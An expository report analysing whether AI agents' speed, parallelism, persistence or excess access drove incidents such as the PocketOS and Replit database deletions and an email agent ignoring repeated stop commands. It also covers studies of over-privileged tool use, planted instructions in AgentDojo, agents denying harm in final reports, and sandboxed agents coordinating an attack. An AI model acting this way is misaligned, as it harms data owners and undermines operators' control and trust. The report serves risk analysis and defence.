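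*ACIDRain* (Warszawski and Bailis, 2017) examined 12 widely used online shop programs and found 22 flaws that simultaneous requests could exploit. In three, a customer could buy one gift card and spend it any number of times by sending several checkout requests at once. The affected software ran on about two million websites.

Few of these shops would have noticed, because flaws of this kind rarely show up when requests are far apart, and even a few transactions a second is a lot for most companies. Slow traffic was another unwritten limit that protected systems built for people, and a program that sends many requests at once removes it. The Bitcoin exchange Flexcoin closed in 2014 after an attacker sent thousands of simultaneous transfer requests and overdrew one account after another. Global News' *Failed Canadian bitcoin bank blames technical flaw* put the loss at about $600,000. That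 theft did not require AI, but a fleet of agents could cause a similar overdraft by accident.

Language models can also lengthen the delay between the check and the record. *Token Budgets* (2026), a study of agents that overspend on computing, demonstrates this with three agents that share a budget of 60 units. Each agent checks the budget, calls the model and records the cost when the call returns. While the first waits for its answer, the other two check the same unspent budget and pass. The three calls cost a total of 69 units in a version with a larger budget, so allowing all three exceeds the limit of 60. The usual fix is to check the budget and reserve the money in one indivisible step. Once the first agent reserves its estimated 31 units, only 29 remain, which is too few for a second reservation of 31.

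The chance of a collision depends heavily on the length of the gap between check and record. Suppose twenty agents each spend from a shared account once an hour, at random times. The chance that another agent's check falls inside the gap is about 0.03% if the gap lasts a twentieth of a second, and 27% if it lasts a minute. If one alert sets off all twenty at once, a collision is close to certain even with a short gap.

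Races can also damage shared work, not only money. The position paper *Multi-Agent Systems Should Prioritize Concurrency Control* (2026) describes coding agents that each make a correct change to a project but together break it, because one worked from an outdated copy of the other's file. Databases prevent this by making one user wait for another, or by cancelling and repeating work that conflicts. Lyu and Zhang (2026) explain in *CoAgent* that these methods suit agents poorly because an agent may spend minutes on one piece of work and many of its changes take effect immediately. In their tests on ten workloads, the standard methods lost nearly all the time saved by running agents in parallel.

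### Do copies of a model act alike?

The total number of mistakes is much harder to limit when agents make the same mistake together than when their mistakes are independent. Suppose each of fifty agents has a 10% chance of making a mistaken purchase each day. If the mistakes are independent, there are five a day on average, and more than 15 in one day would happen less than once in 50,000 days. If all fifty always decide alike, the average is still five a day, but all fifty mistakes happen on the same day, once every ten days on average.

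Mohammadi and Bindschaedler looked for signs that agents respond alike in 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks, including τ-bench, in which agents handle simulated customer service requests. For 165 tasks with at least three attempts each, they compared which outside effects, such as refunds or deletions, the attempts produced. The effects depended on the task far more strongly than chance would explain. This is weak evidence of a risk, because an agent that receives a valid refund request should issue the refund, as competent human clerks would.

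The other benchmark, AgentDojo, tests whether instructions planted in a document or message can mislead an agent. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler took 35 planted instructions that each appeared in at least 20 runs. On average, 84% of the agents that encountered a given instruction produced the same outside effect, and the lowest figure for any instruction was 48%. This is better evidence because the agents were working on different tasks, so only the planted text gave them a shared reason to act alike. At the support company, one sentence in a shared customer note could lead most of the agents that read it to send out data. The analysis sorts effects into broad classes such as "send" and "update", so some of the matching actions may have differed in detail. It also has no figure for people who read the same instruction.

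*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 language models with 301 people by asking them open questions, such as naming a city or a colour. Two copies of the same model gave the same answer 58% of the time, compared with 14% for two people. Copies still matched far more often than people when the instructions rewarded different answers. This is the relevant comparison for a company that replaces fifty different buyers with fifty agents running on one model. But naming a city has no consequences, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

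Results were more mixed when agents did research. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each analyse the same data on immigration and social policy twenty times. Codex's analyses overlapped in their methods much more than those of human research teams did, while Claude Code's were as varied as the humans'.

Different models can also share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three models from different companies on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters.

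| Measurement | Copies of one model | Different models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer to an open question (Ballestero and colleagues) | 58% | 36% | 14% |
| Same answer when rewarded for differing (Ballestero and colleagues) | 27% | | 4% |
| Overlap in research methods (Alizadeh and colleagues) | Codex 0.70, Claude Code about 0.45 | 0.55 | about 0.45 |
| Correlation of forecasting errors (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | | 0.77 | 0.1 to 0.3 |

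Copies of a model still don't always act identically. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sequences of tools a model chose had an average similarity of 0.87, but the details it entered into those tools scored only 0.69, and 0.52 when the request was ambiguous. Twenty copies given a vague order to clean up a database might all choose the delete tool but pick partly different records, so together they could delete more than any one copy would have.

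Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that agents often fail a task they have solved before, even with newer models. This inconsistency is inconvenient for users, but it reduces the risk that many copies of an agent will fail together, because some may complete a task that others fail.

The closest test to Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's purchasing fleet is a simulated freight market in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), where fifty agents each chose one of twenty haulage companies. When the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT, 34 to 38 of the fifty chose the same company on the first day. Unlike Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, this one used real language models to make a commercial choice. However, a simple scoring formula without AI also concentrated demand on a few companies, so much of the agreement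 may come from giving every agent the same information and goal. Human buyers with a common checklist might converge as well. The favourite's limited capacity and rising price then pushed many agents towards its competitors, but a database that accepts every deletion has no comparable check on agents making the same choice.

According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), AI agents in experiments at the US Federal Reserve herded less than people did (they followed others less) and relied mostly on their own information. This doesn't contradict the freight result, because agents that ignore each other can still buy at the same time if they all receive the same alert.

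### Whether more agents, or different ones, even things out

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for how much a larger group helps. If *N* agents each have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ)σ² / *N* + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks the first term towards zero and leaves the second unchanged. Both terms were estimated by giving seven models 64 trading scenarios and removing the part of each trade that a simple response to the price explained. The variance of the remainder was 0.021 for a single model and could not fall below 0.010, about half as much, however many agents took part. Some of this remaining variation may be sensible, since the models could also see price trends and analysts' views, and a good trader might react to those.

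In a simulated market, agreement among AI agents did no harm when their information was right. Replacing random traders with the agents brought prices closer to the asset's true value. But when all the agents received the same false commentary, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of the random traders.

Evidence is mixed on whether a company can protect itself by running models from several developers. Ballestero and colleagues found that agreement fell from 58% between copies of a model to 36% between different models, still well above the 14% for people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer. Ross and colleagues found no significant effect of sharing a developer in their small sample of 21 pairs of models, and both studies found that more capable models resemble each other more. In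 the freight market, splitting the agents among three developers' models made no clear difference to the concentration, but showing each agent how much capacity the haulage companies had left cut it by a third.

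## What does persistence add to the risk?

A single agent that works no faster than a person can still be riskier, because it makes more attempts with the same permission and each attempt is another chance for something to go wrong. It works through nights and weekends, tries again after a failure, and starts jobs on a schedule without anyone asking.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The earlier formula for mistaken deletions, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, also gives the chance of at least one harmful error in *n* tasks if the errors are independent. Suppose *p*, the chance of a harmful error in each task, is 0.1%. A support worker who handles 20 tasks a day then has about a 2% daily chance of a harmful error, and an agent that handles 1,000 has about a 63% chance. The agent doesn't have to be especially fast, since it has 86 seconds for each task if it works 24 hours a day. At the same speed,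 it would finish 292 tasks in the worker's seven-hour day and have a 25% chance of a harmful error.

Long hours add risk even at a human pace. The worker spends 21 minutes on each task and completes 100 a week. An agent that works at the same speed but never stops completes 480, which raises the chance of at least one error in a week from about 10% to 38%.

These comparisons assume that the agent does more work than the worker, since doing the same work faster doesn't add errors. If a single agent does fifty times as much work as one worker, its error rate would have to be fifty times lower to match the worker's 2% daily risk.

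Many errors are also repairable. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions that customers' agents took with its Claude models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, according to Claude's own classification. If errors were equally likely in every kind of action, an agent that made one error a day would make an irreversible one about every 125 days.

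### When errors aren't independent

An agent that applies the same model and instructions to every task may make the same error repeatedly or never make it. Suppose one agent in 1,000 has misread its instructions and gets all 1,000 of its daily tasks wrong, while the others get everything right. The average error rate is still 0.1%, but an agent picked at random has a 0.1% chance of making any error in a day, rather than the 63% chance it would have if errors were independent.

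Most real cases probably fall in between. Suppose an administrator thinks it equally likely that an agent has a flaw that causes errors in 0.2% of its tasks or has no flaw. The average error rate is again 0.1%, but the chance of an error in 1,000 tasks is 43%. A first day without errors would then lower the chance that the flaw exists from 50% to 12%. Under the independence formula, the next day's risk would still be 63%.

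A clean record is less reassuring if the agent's work changes. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) models a system whose quality fluctuates randomly but tends to decline, and calculates how long it can run before quality falls below an acceptable minimum. The average time is the system's initial margin above the minimum divided by its average rate of decline. A system that starts 10 points above the minimum and tends to lose half a point a day would reach it after about 20 days on average.

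Long runs can also cause errors. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), five agents each carried out a research project in a separate run. The software automatically shortened an agent's conversation when it grew too long. After this happened, three of the five agents made the same mistake. They took an old message for a new one and extended their own deadlines by up to 260 seconds, though the extra time did no harm.

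### How long agents run unattended

Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. In spring 2026, jellyfishresearch took a similar measurement at companies that use Claude Code, but included time the agent spent waiting (*AI Agent Autonomy*). In experiments, agents have worked without human involvement for much longer. The five research agents worked with no human action after the start. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), software restarted the agents every hour and automatically asked them to continue whenever they stopped.

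| Setting | Time without human input |
|---|---|
| Claude Code users, to January 2026 (Anthropic) | median about 45 seconds; top 0.1% over 45 minutes |
| Claude Code at companies, spring 2026 (jellyfishresearch) | median 1 minute; top 1% over 27 minutes; top 0.1% over 94 minutes |
| Research agents, October 2026 (*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*) | 6.5 to 11.7 hours of active work |
| Agents with hourly restarts, October 2026 (*Is this machine playing?*) | tens of hours |

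The experiments show what is possible, while the first two rows describe ordinary use and may already be out of date. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, says that this setting, which replaces most human approvals with an automated check, makes it more practical to leave agents running for hours. One customer, the self-driving company Nuro, runs research agents overnight.

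The length of a run is a poor guide to the number of attempts. In one of the longest runs jellyfishresearch looked at, an agent repeated a scheduled job every ten minutes and produced nothing. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) explains that agents which appear to run indefinitely are idle most of the time. An event or a timer wakes them, and they do a piece of work, save some notes and go idle again.

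An agent that starts every ten minutes runs 144 times a day, perhaps for only a few seconds each time. If one run in 10,000 causes harm, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one harmful run is 1.4% in a day but more than 99% over a year.

### Access that people never use

The probability of harm in each attempt depends partly on what the agent can reach. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, which drew on more than 500 risk assessments, found that cloud identities use 1% of their permissions. Those identities included apps, scripts and other software, which outnumbered humans ten to one. Over 60% of all identities had used none of their permissions in 90 days. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* put the share of permissions used at 2% and classed half of all permissions as high-risk. Microsoft was selling a product for removing unused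 permissions at the time.

The best figure for how much people use their permissions comes from Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), which covered 2.4 million workers with 3.6 billion permissions, an average of 1,500 each. The workers used 4% of these permissions in 90 days, or about 60 each. Almost a third of the workers could change or delete sensitive data. According to SecurityBuzz's *Why Enterprise Permissions Are AI's Most Dangerous Inheritance*, even the workers who were active in that period used only 17% of their permissions. Oso has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells permission controls. Also, 90 days is too short to show that a permission is unnecessary, since an accountant, for example, may need some permissions only at the end of the year.

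Software often has too much access because nobody changed a default. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) examined 447,238 workflows, the scripts that GitHub runs automatically to test or publish code, and found that 99.8% could write to the project as well as read it. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found in a much smaller sample that 71.2% didn't specify any permissions and 96.3% set no time limit on their jobs.

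A script follows steps its programmer fixed in advance, so it doesn't use its spare permissions unless an attacker takes it over. People may not know about their spare permissions, or may hesitate to use them. An agent chooses its own steps, so it may try the available tools until one works.

### What agents do when a tool fails

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested this with 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools, any of which could complete it. Three were standard, and three had more power than the task needed. In one task, the agent had to record an employee's new manager. It could use the normal personnel system, which checks the change and notifies people, or write directly to the database and skip the checks. The standard tools sometimes returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection.

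Six of the eleven models used a powerful tool in more than 30% of tasks before they had tried all the standard ones. Three models stayed below 10%. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, repeated the test on eight models and also counted every use of a powerful tool, however late:

| Model | Early use, original | Early use, repeat | Any use, repeat |
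|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% |

DeepSeek and Llama were among the six models above 30% in the original test but fell well below it in the repeat, so the count of six is not very stable. The count also leaves out a lot of unnecessary use of powerful tools. Kimi usually tried all three standard tools before turning to a powerful one, although a second try with any standard tool would have worked.

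Tool failure was the main trigger for using powerful tools in the two smaller Qwen models. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of tasks when everything worked, and used one early in 56.6% when the standard tools failed at first. In the original test, GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one standard tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The chance of overreach can therefore rise with each retry, whereas the formula for repeated attempts keeps it constant.

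Suppose 1% of the support agent's tasks run into a failure, and the agent responds to 10% of those failures with a tool that does harm. That is the 0.1% chance per task used earlier, or one harmful action a day at 1,000 tasks a day. If the company removes the tool, this source of harm disappears no matter how many tasks the agent attempts.

Instructions help too, but less reliably. When the repeat study labelled each tool's power and told the models to prefer the least powerful one, total use of powerful tools fell from 77.2% to 39.3% for Qwen3.5-397B and from 16.0% to 2.4% for GPT-5.2. Labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. Claude used powerful tools at a low rate, but without the extra instruction it usually stopped and reported the errors, and it finished only 20% of the tasks.

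Both studies tested older models with simulated tools, but similar behaviour has occurred in real work. Anthropic describes a Claude agent that was supposed to set up read-only access to billing data but tried to use a role with full administrative control. Another tried to publish a report on a public site after an upload to an internal drive failed. An automated check blocked both actions. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry group, 53% of organisations reported that agents had exceeded their intended permissions. A company that sells agent security commissioned the survey.

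### Credentials that outlive the task

When an employee leaves, the company has an occasion to withdraw access, but an agent's task may end without anyone noticing, leaving its credential valid. *Held While Waiting* (2026) measured a small version of this in the computing environments that agents run in. After a 33-second conversation that nobody formally closed, the environment stayed open for another 15 minutes, so in total it lasted 28 times as long as the conversation. The study is about computing resources, but a login stored in such an environment could remain available for just as long. An intruder or a leftover background job might use that login while the agent is idle.

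Other credentials last much longer. Microsoft's 2023 report found that more than 45% of organisations had access keys that nobody had replaced for at least six months. An agent that runs every ten minutes could use such a key for about 26,000 runs in six months. The exposure window begins only with the first harmful action, but a forgotten key makes that action possible long after the work is done.

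Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, which lends an agent extra access for a limited time. In their example, permission to read lasts at most 60 minutes and permission to write at most 20, and the agent can return either early. An agent that has read private data still has it after the permission ends, so for the rest of the session the system refuses any request for access that would let the agent publish. Such rules are harder to apply to an always-on agent, because its job has no natural end and its saved notes carry over from one run to the next.

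### Slow accumulation

Short-lived credentials don't stop an agent that keeps getting new ones and takes a little each time. Suppose the support company lets each login read 100 customer records an hour. A worker who reads at the limit for seven hours a day, five days a week, would need about 29 weeks to get through all 100,000 records. An agent that never stops would need about six weeks, without exceeding the limit.

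More elaborate limits can have the same weakness. Parkinson and colleagues' proposal charges an agent for each minute it holds extra access, raises the price when requests come close together, and refills the agent's budget over time. In their simulated attack, an agent requests access to another private code repository every minute, and its budget can't cover a ninth. With the same settings, an agent that requested one repository an hour and gave up access after a minute would pay a surcharge of only about 8%, and its budget would recover long before the next request. It could read all 48 private repositories in two days, although the rule against publishing would still apply within the session. Preventing the reading would require a limit on total access over days or weeks.

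Permissions can build up in the same way. Under the proposal, an agent's owner may make a temporary permission permanent if the agent needs it often. Parkinson and colleagues warn that permissions that are each reasonable can add up to far too much access. An agent that gained one permanent permission a month would have twelve more after a year, even if nobody had decided it should hold all twelve at once.

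## Was it tempo or excess access that caused the recorded incidents?

Tempo contributed to an incident only if a slower agent, or fewer agents, would have done less harm with the same permissions. News stories about AI agents often report how fast the damage happened, as in April 2026, when a company's main database disappeared in nine seconds, but speed alone doesn't meet this test. Excess access contributed only if the agent did the harm with permissions its task didn't need. If needed permissions counted too, every deletion would be an access problem, because deleting anything requires permission. An incident can meet one of these tests, both, or neither.

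Four questions help to tell the two apart:

- How many actions did the harm take?
- Would a person with the same permission probably have done the same?
- Could anyone have stepped in?
- Which control would have prevented it?

The second question allows for another explanation, which is that the agent made a choice few people would make at any speed.

### One call at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies to manage bookings and customers. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, where developers test changes. Jer Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage behind a database, at the hosting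 company Railway. It searched for an API token, found one in an unrelated file, and deleted the production database, which held the live bookings.

Accounts differ on which credential the agent found. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says it was an AWS key. Crane and Railway both say it was a Railway token, and both print the same command, a single call to an operation named volumeDelete. Railway's account appears in a statement by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane blames Railway for much of the loss, so the two had little reason to support each other's version, and their agreement settles both the credential and the number of calls. The nine-second figure comes from Crane.

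A single call did all the damage, so the agent's speed did not affect how much damage was done. Even a limit of one deletion a day would have allowed that call. A slower agent might have given someone time to object when it began searching for a token, but neither Crane nor Abdelwahab mentions anyone watching.

Excess access contributed, since a task in staging doesn't require the power to delete production data. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says that every Railway token has full power over an account. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offered tokens confined to one workspace, project or environment, but admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. A project token might still have reached the production volume, because the domains presumably belonged to live services in the same project. A token limited to certain operations,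 which Crane proposes, would have stopped the deletion call.

Most developers with a login problem in a test system probably wouldn't take a token from an unrelated file and use it to delete a volume, but they might well have shared the agent's misunderstanding. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Such explanations are weak evidence. When Wang, Alam and colleagues had agents repeat reported incidents in simulations (*Replication of Agentic Security Events*, 2026), Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

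There is better evidence that some agents will use a credential they come across. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave small language models database tasks with restricted permissions and planted an administrator's credential in one of the tables. Most agents never saw it. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, saw it 70 times and used it in 20 of those cases, usually after the database had refused a request. No people did the same tasks, so the study can't show how much more often agents do this than people.

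Nobody could have interrupted a nine-second deletion, but an undo option would have given PocketOS time to respond. Railway already kept the data for 48 hours when a customer deleted a volume through its web dashboard. The same deletion through the API took effect at once, according to a reply on Railway's behalf in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread on the company's forum. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have been ample.

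The same permission was therefore riskier when the agent used it than when a person used it through the dashboard. The interface caused the difference, because an ordinary script that made the same call could not have undone it either.

Crane wrote the post more than 30 hours after the deletion. PocketOS was then running on a three-month-old backup, because the newer ones had been on the deleted volume, and its customers were reconstructing bookings from payment records. Railway later recovered all the data, and it now also applies the 48-hour delay to API deletions and to the backups.

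### Replit's shared database

A similar deletion happened in July 2025, when the founder of the company SaaStr was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The founder had declared a code freeze and told the agent many times to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted the production database anyway and then said nobody could restore it, but Kaya and colleagues recount that Replit's rollback function did.

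The number of actions is less certain than at PocketOS. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) says that the agent issued "several consequential commands" without approval for each one, but doesn't say how many of them the deletion required.

In a reconstruction by Wang and colleagues, a user asks an agent to fix a broken search function. The application's tests use the production database and recreate one of its tables, so a single test run to check the repair wipes 1,206 live records. The researchers also built a control version that was identical except that the tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the production database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

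The same models worked at the same speed in both versions, so speed can't explain the difference. The versions differed in whether an ordinary test could reach live data. The experiment shows that a shared database is enough to cause such a loss, but Wang and colleagues couldn't see Replit's logs, and the original agent may have deleted the data in another way.

If the tests were responsible, a person could easily have made the same mistake, because running tests after a repair is good practice and normally harmless. The freeze might have made a person more careful, as it did some agents. When Wang and colleagues ran the reconstruction in two commercial products, Codex and Claude Code, both asked for permission, and neither deleted anything in three sessions each. The founder had already told the agent not to make changes, but the agent still had permission to make them. A separate development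 database would have prevented the loss even if the agent had ignored every instruction.

### The inbox that kept emptying

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, used an agent called OpenClaw to sort email. In February 2026 Yue asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until told to. The instruction had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that the software shortened the agent's conversation to make room and lost the instruction to wait. Similar shortening had led the research agents in the previous section to extend their own deadlines. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts about the incident and describes the screenshots.

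The agent then began deleting. At 6:00 pm Yue asked from a phone what it was doing. Yue wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on, and one of its commands included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". It stopped only after Yue ran to the Mac mini it was running on. Wang and colleagues put the loss at more than 200 emails.

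Tempo probably mattered here, because Yue noticed the deletions while they were happening and the agent deleted more emails with each minute of delay. If it deleted 200 emails in the three minutes between Yue's first and last messages, it deleted more than one a second. A person who looked at each email for five seconds before deleting it would have deleted 36 in that time. But the agent may have deleted many emails before Yue noticed, and a person can also select hundreds and delete them all at once. The published messages don't show how many emails a faster response would have saved.

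The agent's persistence made a clearer difference. A human assistant might also have forgotten the instruction to wait, but would almost certainly have stopped when told "Do not do that". Yue had to get to the computer to intervene, and the agent kept going in the meantime.

Yue's case also involved excess access. The agent needed only read access to suggest deletions. With that alone, it couldn't have removed any email, even if it had lost its instructions and ignored every message sent to it. One of its commands moved emails to the trash, so Yue may have been able to recover some of them.

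Approval for each deletion could also have helped, but only if the approval system could count deletions. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) considers how its proposed checks would have applied to this case. If the agent had deleted each email through a dedicated tool, and the software had recorded what Yue approved, the checks could have identified every unapproved deletion. With general-purpose shell commands, which the screenshots show, the checks could have flagged only the commands, not each deletion. A rate limit on commands would have had the same weakness, because a single command can delete dozens of emails.

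### Amazon's outage and the Kiro tool

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud, failed in one region in mainland China. The Financial Times reported the failure in February 2026 in *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*. According to GeekWire, the newspaper's four sources described a 13-hour interruption that followed changes by Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. Engineers had let Kiro work on the system, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the Financial Times that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, although such changes normally require it.

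Amazon published a reply the next day, attributing the interruption to a misconfigured role. It said the same problem could have happened with any developer tool, with or without AI, or through manual action, and that no customers had asked about the interruption. The Decoder quotes the company as saying that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro, by default, asks for authorisation before it acts.

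Both accounts describe too much access, and neither mentions Kiro's speed. They differ on whether the choice of tool mattered. A person could have caused the outage, as Amazon argues, but Amazon hasn't shown that a person was equally likely to. An engineer with the same role might have tried a smaller repair before deleting the whole environment. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable" and that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without intervention. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and Amazon was defending a product it sells.

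Kiro could have deleted the environment with one command or with dozens; the number is unknown. The 13 hours are how long the service was down, not how quickly Kiro caused the outage. Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the deletion in a simulated cloud system and couldn't. They attribute such failed attempts to reports that describe the harmful command but leave out most of the session before it.

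If Kiro had asked for authorisation, as Amazon says it does by default, somebody could have stepped in. Neither account explains whether the engineers had turned that setting off or had approved the deletion. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, and its statement doesn't limit the rule to AI tools. A reviewer would probably have objected to a plan to delete the environment, whether it came from Kiro or from a colleague, so the remedy is consistent with both accounts.

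The Financial Times also reported a second AI-related outage. Amazon called the claim that the outage had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company. In a related dispute in March, Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone had removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that its systems had let an engineering team's error spread further than it should have.

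### Which cases depended on tempo?

Three other incidents help show how common each pattern is. In February 2026, a coding agent at DataTalks.Club ran a command that deletes all the cloud resources listed in a file. The file was out of date, and the command removed the production database and its automatic backups. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* describes an agent that misread the location of a folder and ran a command that deleted a user's home directory. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* repeats a developer's claim, from a Reddit post since deleted, that Claude Code erased 48,218 files. That is 468 files a second, but a computer can delete files at that rate after a single command, whether a person or an agent runs it.

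| Group | Case | Actions behind the harm | Control likely to have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call sufficed | PocketOS | one API call | token limited by operation, or delayed deletion |
| | DataTalks.Club | one command | no access to production, or approval |
| | Home directory | one command | approval of the exact command |
| | Replit (probably) | one test run in the reconstruction | separate database |
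| Tempo mattered | Yue's inbox | repeated bulk deletions | read-only access, or a working remote stop |
| Undecided | AWS Cost Explorer | unknown | narrower role, or second approval |
| | 48,218 files | unknown | unknown |

In the cases that involved a single call, backups mattered more than speed. Kaya and colleagues tested backups without an agent, using a script that made 22 typical mistakes in four kinds of database. They could restore the protected records every time with the minimum backup that each database's developers recommend. The data at Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS also came back from a backup or recovery system that the agent couldn't reach.

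But removing excess access doesn't prevent every loss. In the same study's tests with agents, the restricted permissions still let them delete individual records in most databases, because applications often need to. The restrictions eliminated the loss of original records in two databases but made almost no difference in four others. In those four, between a third and a little over half of the loss came from agents that followed a deletion instruction planted in the data. Tempo therefore still matters when an agent needs to delete records.

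The largest recorded incident with parallel agents doesn't fit the table, because the agents had no permission for what they did. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of thousands of agents in isolated environments. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without knowing where it came from. OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents. Their large number probably helped the agents organise, but nobody has shown that a smaller group would have failed.

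Wang and colleagues reproduced only the first step of that incident, with 70 agents, 35 of which lacked a key they needed for their task. When the agents' settings listed a shared message board, 11 of those 35 posted requests for help there. When the settings listed a read-only copy instead, none of the 70 agents posted. A small difference in access again changed what the agents did, though this experiment didn't vary their number or speed.

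### What incident collections can and can't show

Tempo may contribute even to an incident that involved only one call. Agents that work through thousands of tasks have more chances to send a disastrous call, as the formula for repeated attempts showed. This effect can't be seen in the details of a single incident. Measuring it would require counts of the tasks that agents and people each completed safely. Several organisations collect incidents, but none of the collections includes either count.

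*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, reports 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. This is evidence that such accidents happen repeatedly, but not that agents cause more of them than people with the same permissions. Cyera sells a product called Agent Guardian, so it benefits if customers find the number alarming.

Kumar and colleagues catalogued 487 disclosures from 2022 to 2026, but their catalogue is of little use for separating the effects of tempo and access, because the field for an agent's access to tools is marked unknown in every record. In 390 records, the sources also don't show whether any safeguard worked. Ninety-two of the disclosures involved failures without an attacker, and 87 of those caused actual harm. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer also sells agent security products, warn that the records can't be used to calculate failure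 rates.

The same catalogue's raw figures on autonomy are misleading because of how its cases were selected. Among the 336 cases in which a generative AI system acted, 54% of those with fully autonomous systems involved actual harm, compared with 8% of those with simple assistants. Most of the assistant cases were security researchers' demonstrations, which rarely harm anyone, while many of the autonomous cases were recorded because something had gone wrong. When Kumar and colleagues gave every group in the full catalogue the same mix of sources, the shares became 45% for fully autonomous systems and 42% for assistants. These adjusted figures are also uncertain, since some of the categories behind them contain only one or two cases.

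Wang and colleagues checked their sources more closely. They collected 253 reported incidents, corrected 76 of the records and found two that the original sources contradicted. One was the Tom's Hardware story *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. The broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. Anyone collecting incidents from headlines would have counted it as an agent's mistake, and the same mistake might never have made the news without an AI angle.

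Wang and colleagues found 72 incidents with real-world harm that qualified for their study, and 62 of them had no attacker. The most common causes were acting on the wrong target, in 23 cases, and "unchecked authority", in 21. "Unchecked authority" covers powerful actions for which a human process would have required a confirmation, a limit or a narrower scope. These figures fit the view that access matters more than tempo, but the study's nine possible causes don't include speed, volume or the number of agents, so the incident with Yue's inbox could appear in the data only under another cause.

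The simulations provide more direct evidence. Each agent could take only one action per turn and had at most 10 to 26 turns, depending on the setting. Five current models reproduced the harm in 57 of 108 reconstructions. Older models or changes to the setup reproduced it in another 39, three of which needed more turns. Most of these harms therefore needed no more than a few dozen actions by one agent. But a single action could be a command that affects thousands of files, and short simulations are badly suited to reproducing harm that builds up over days.

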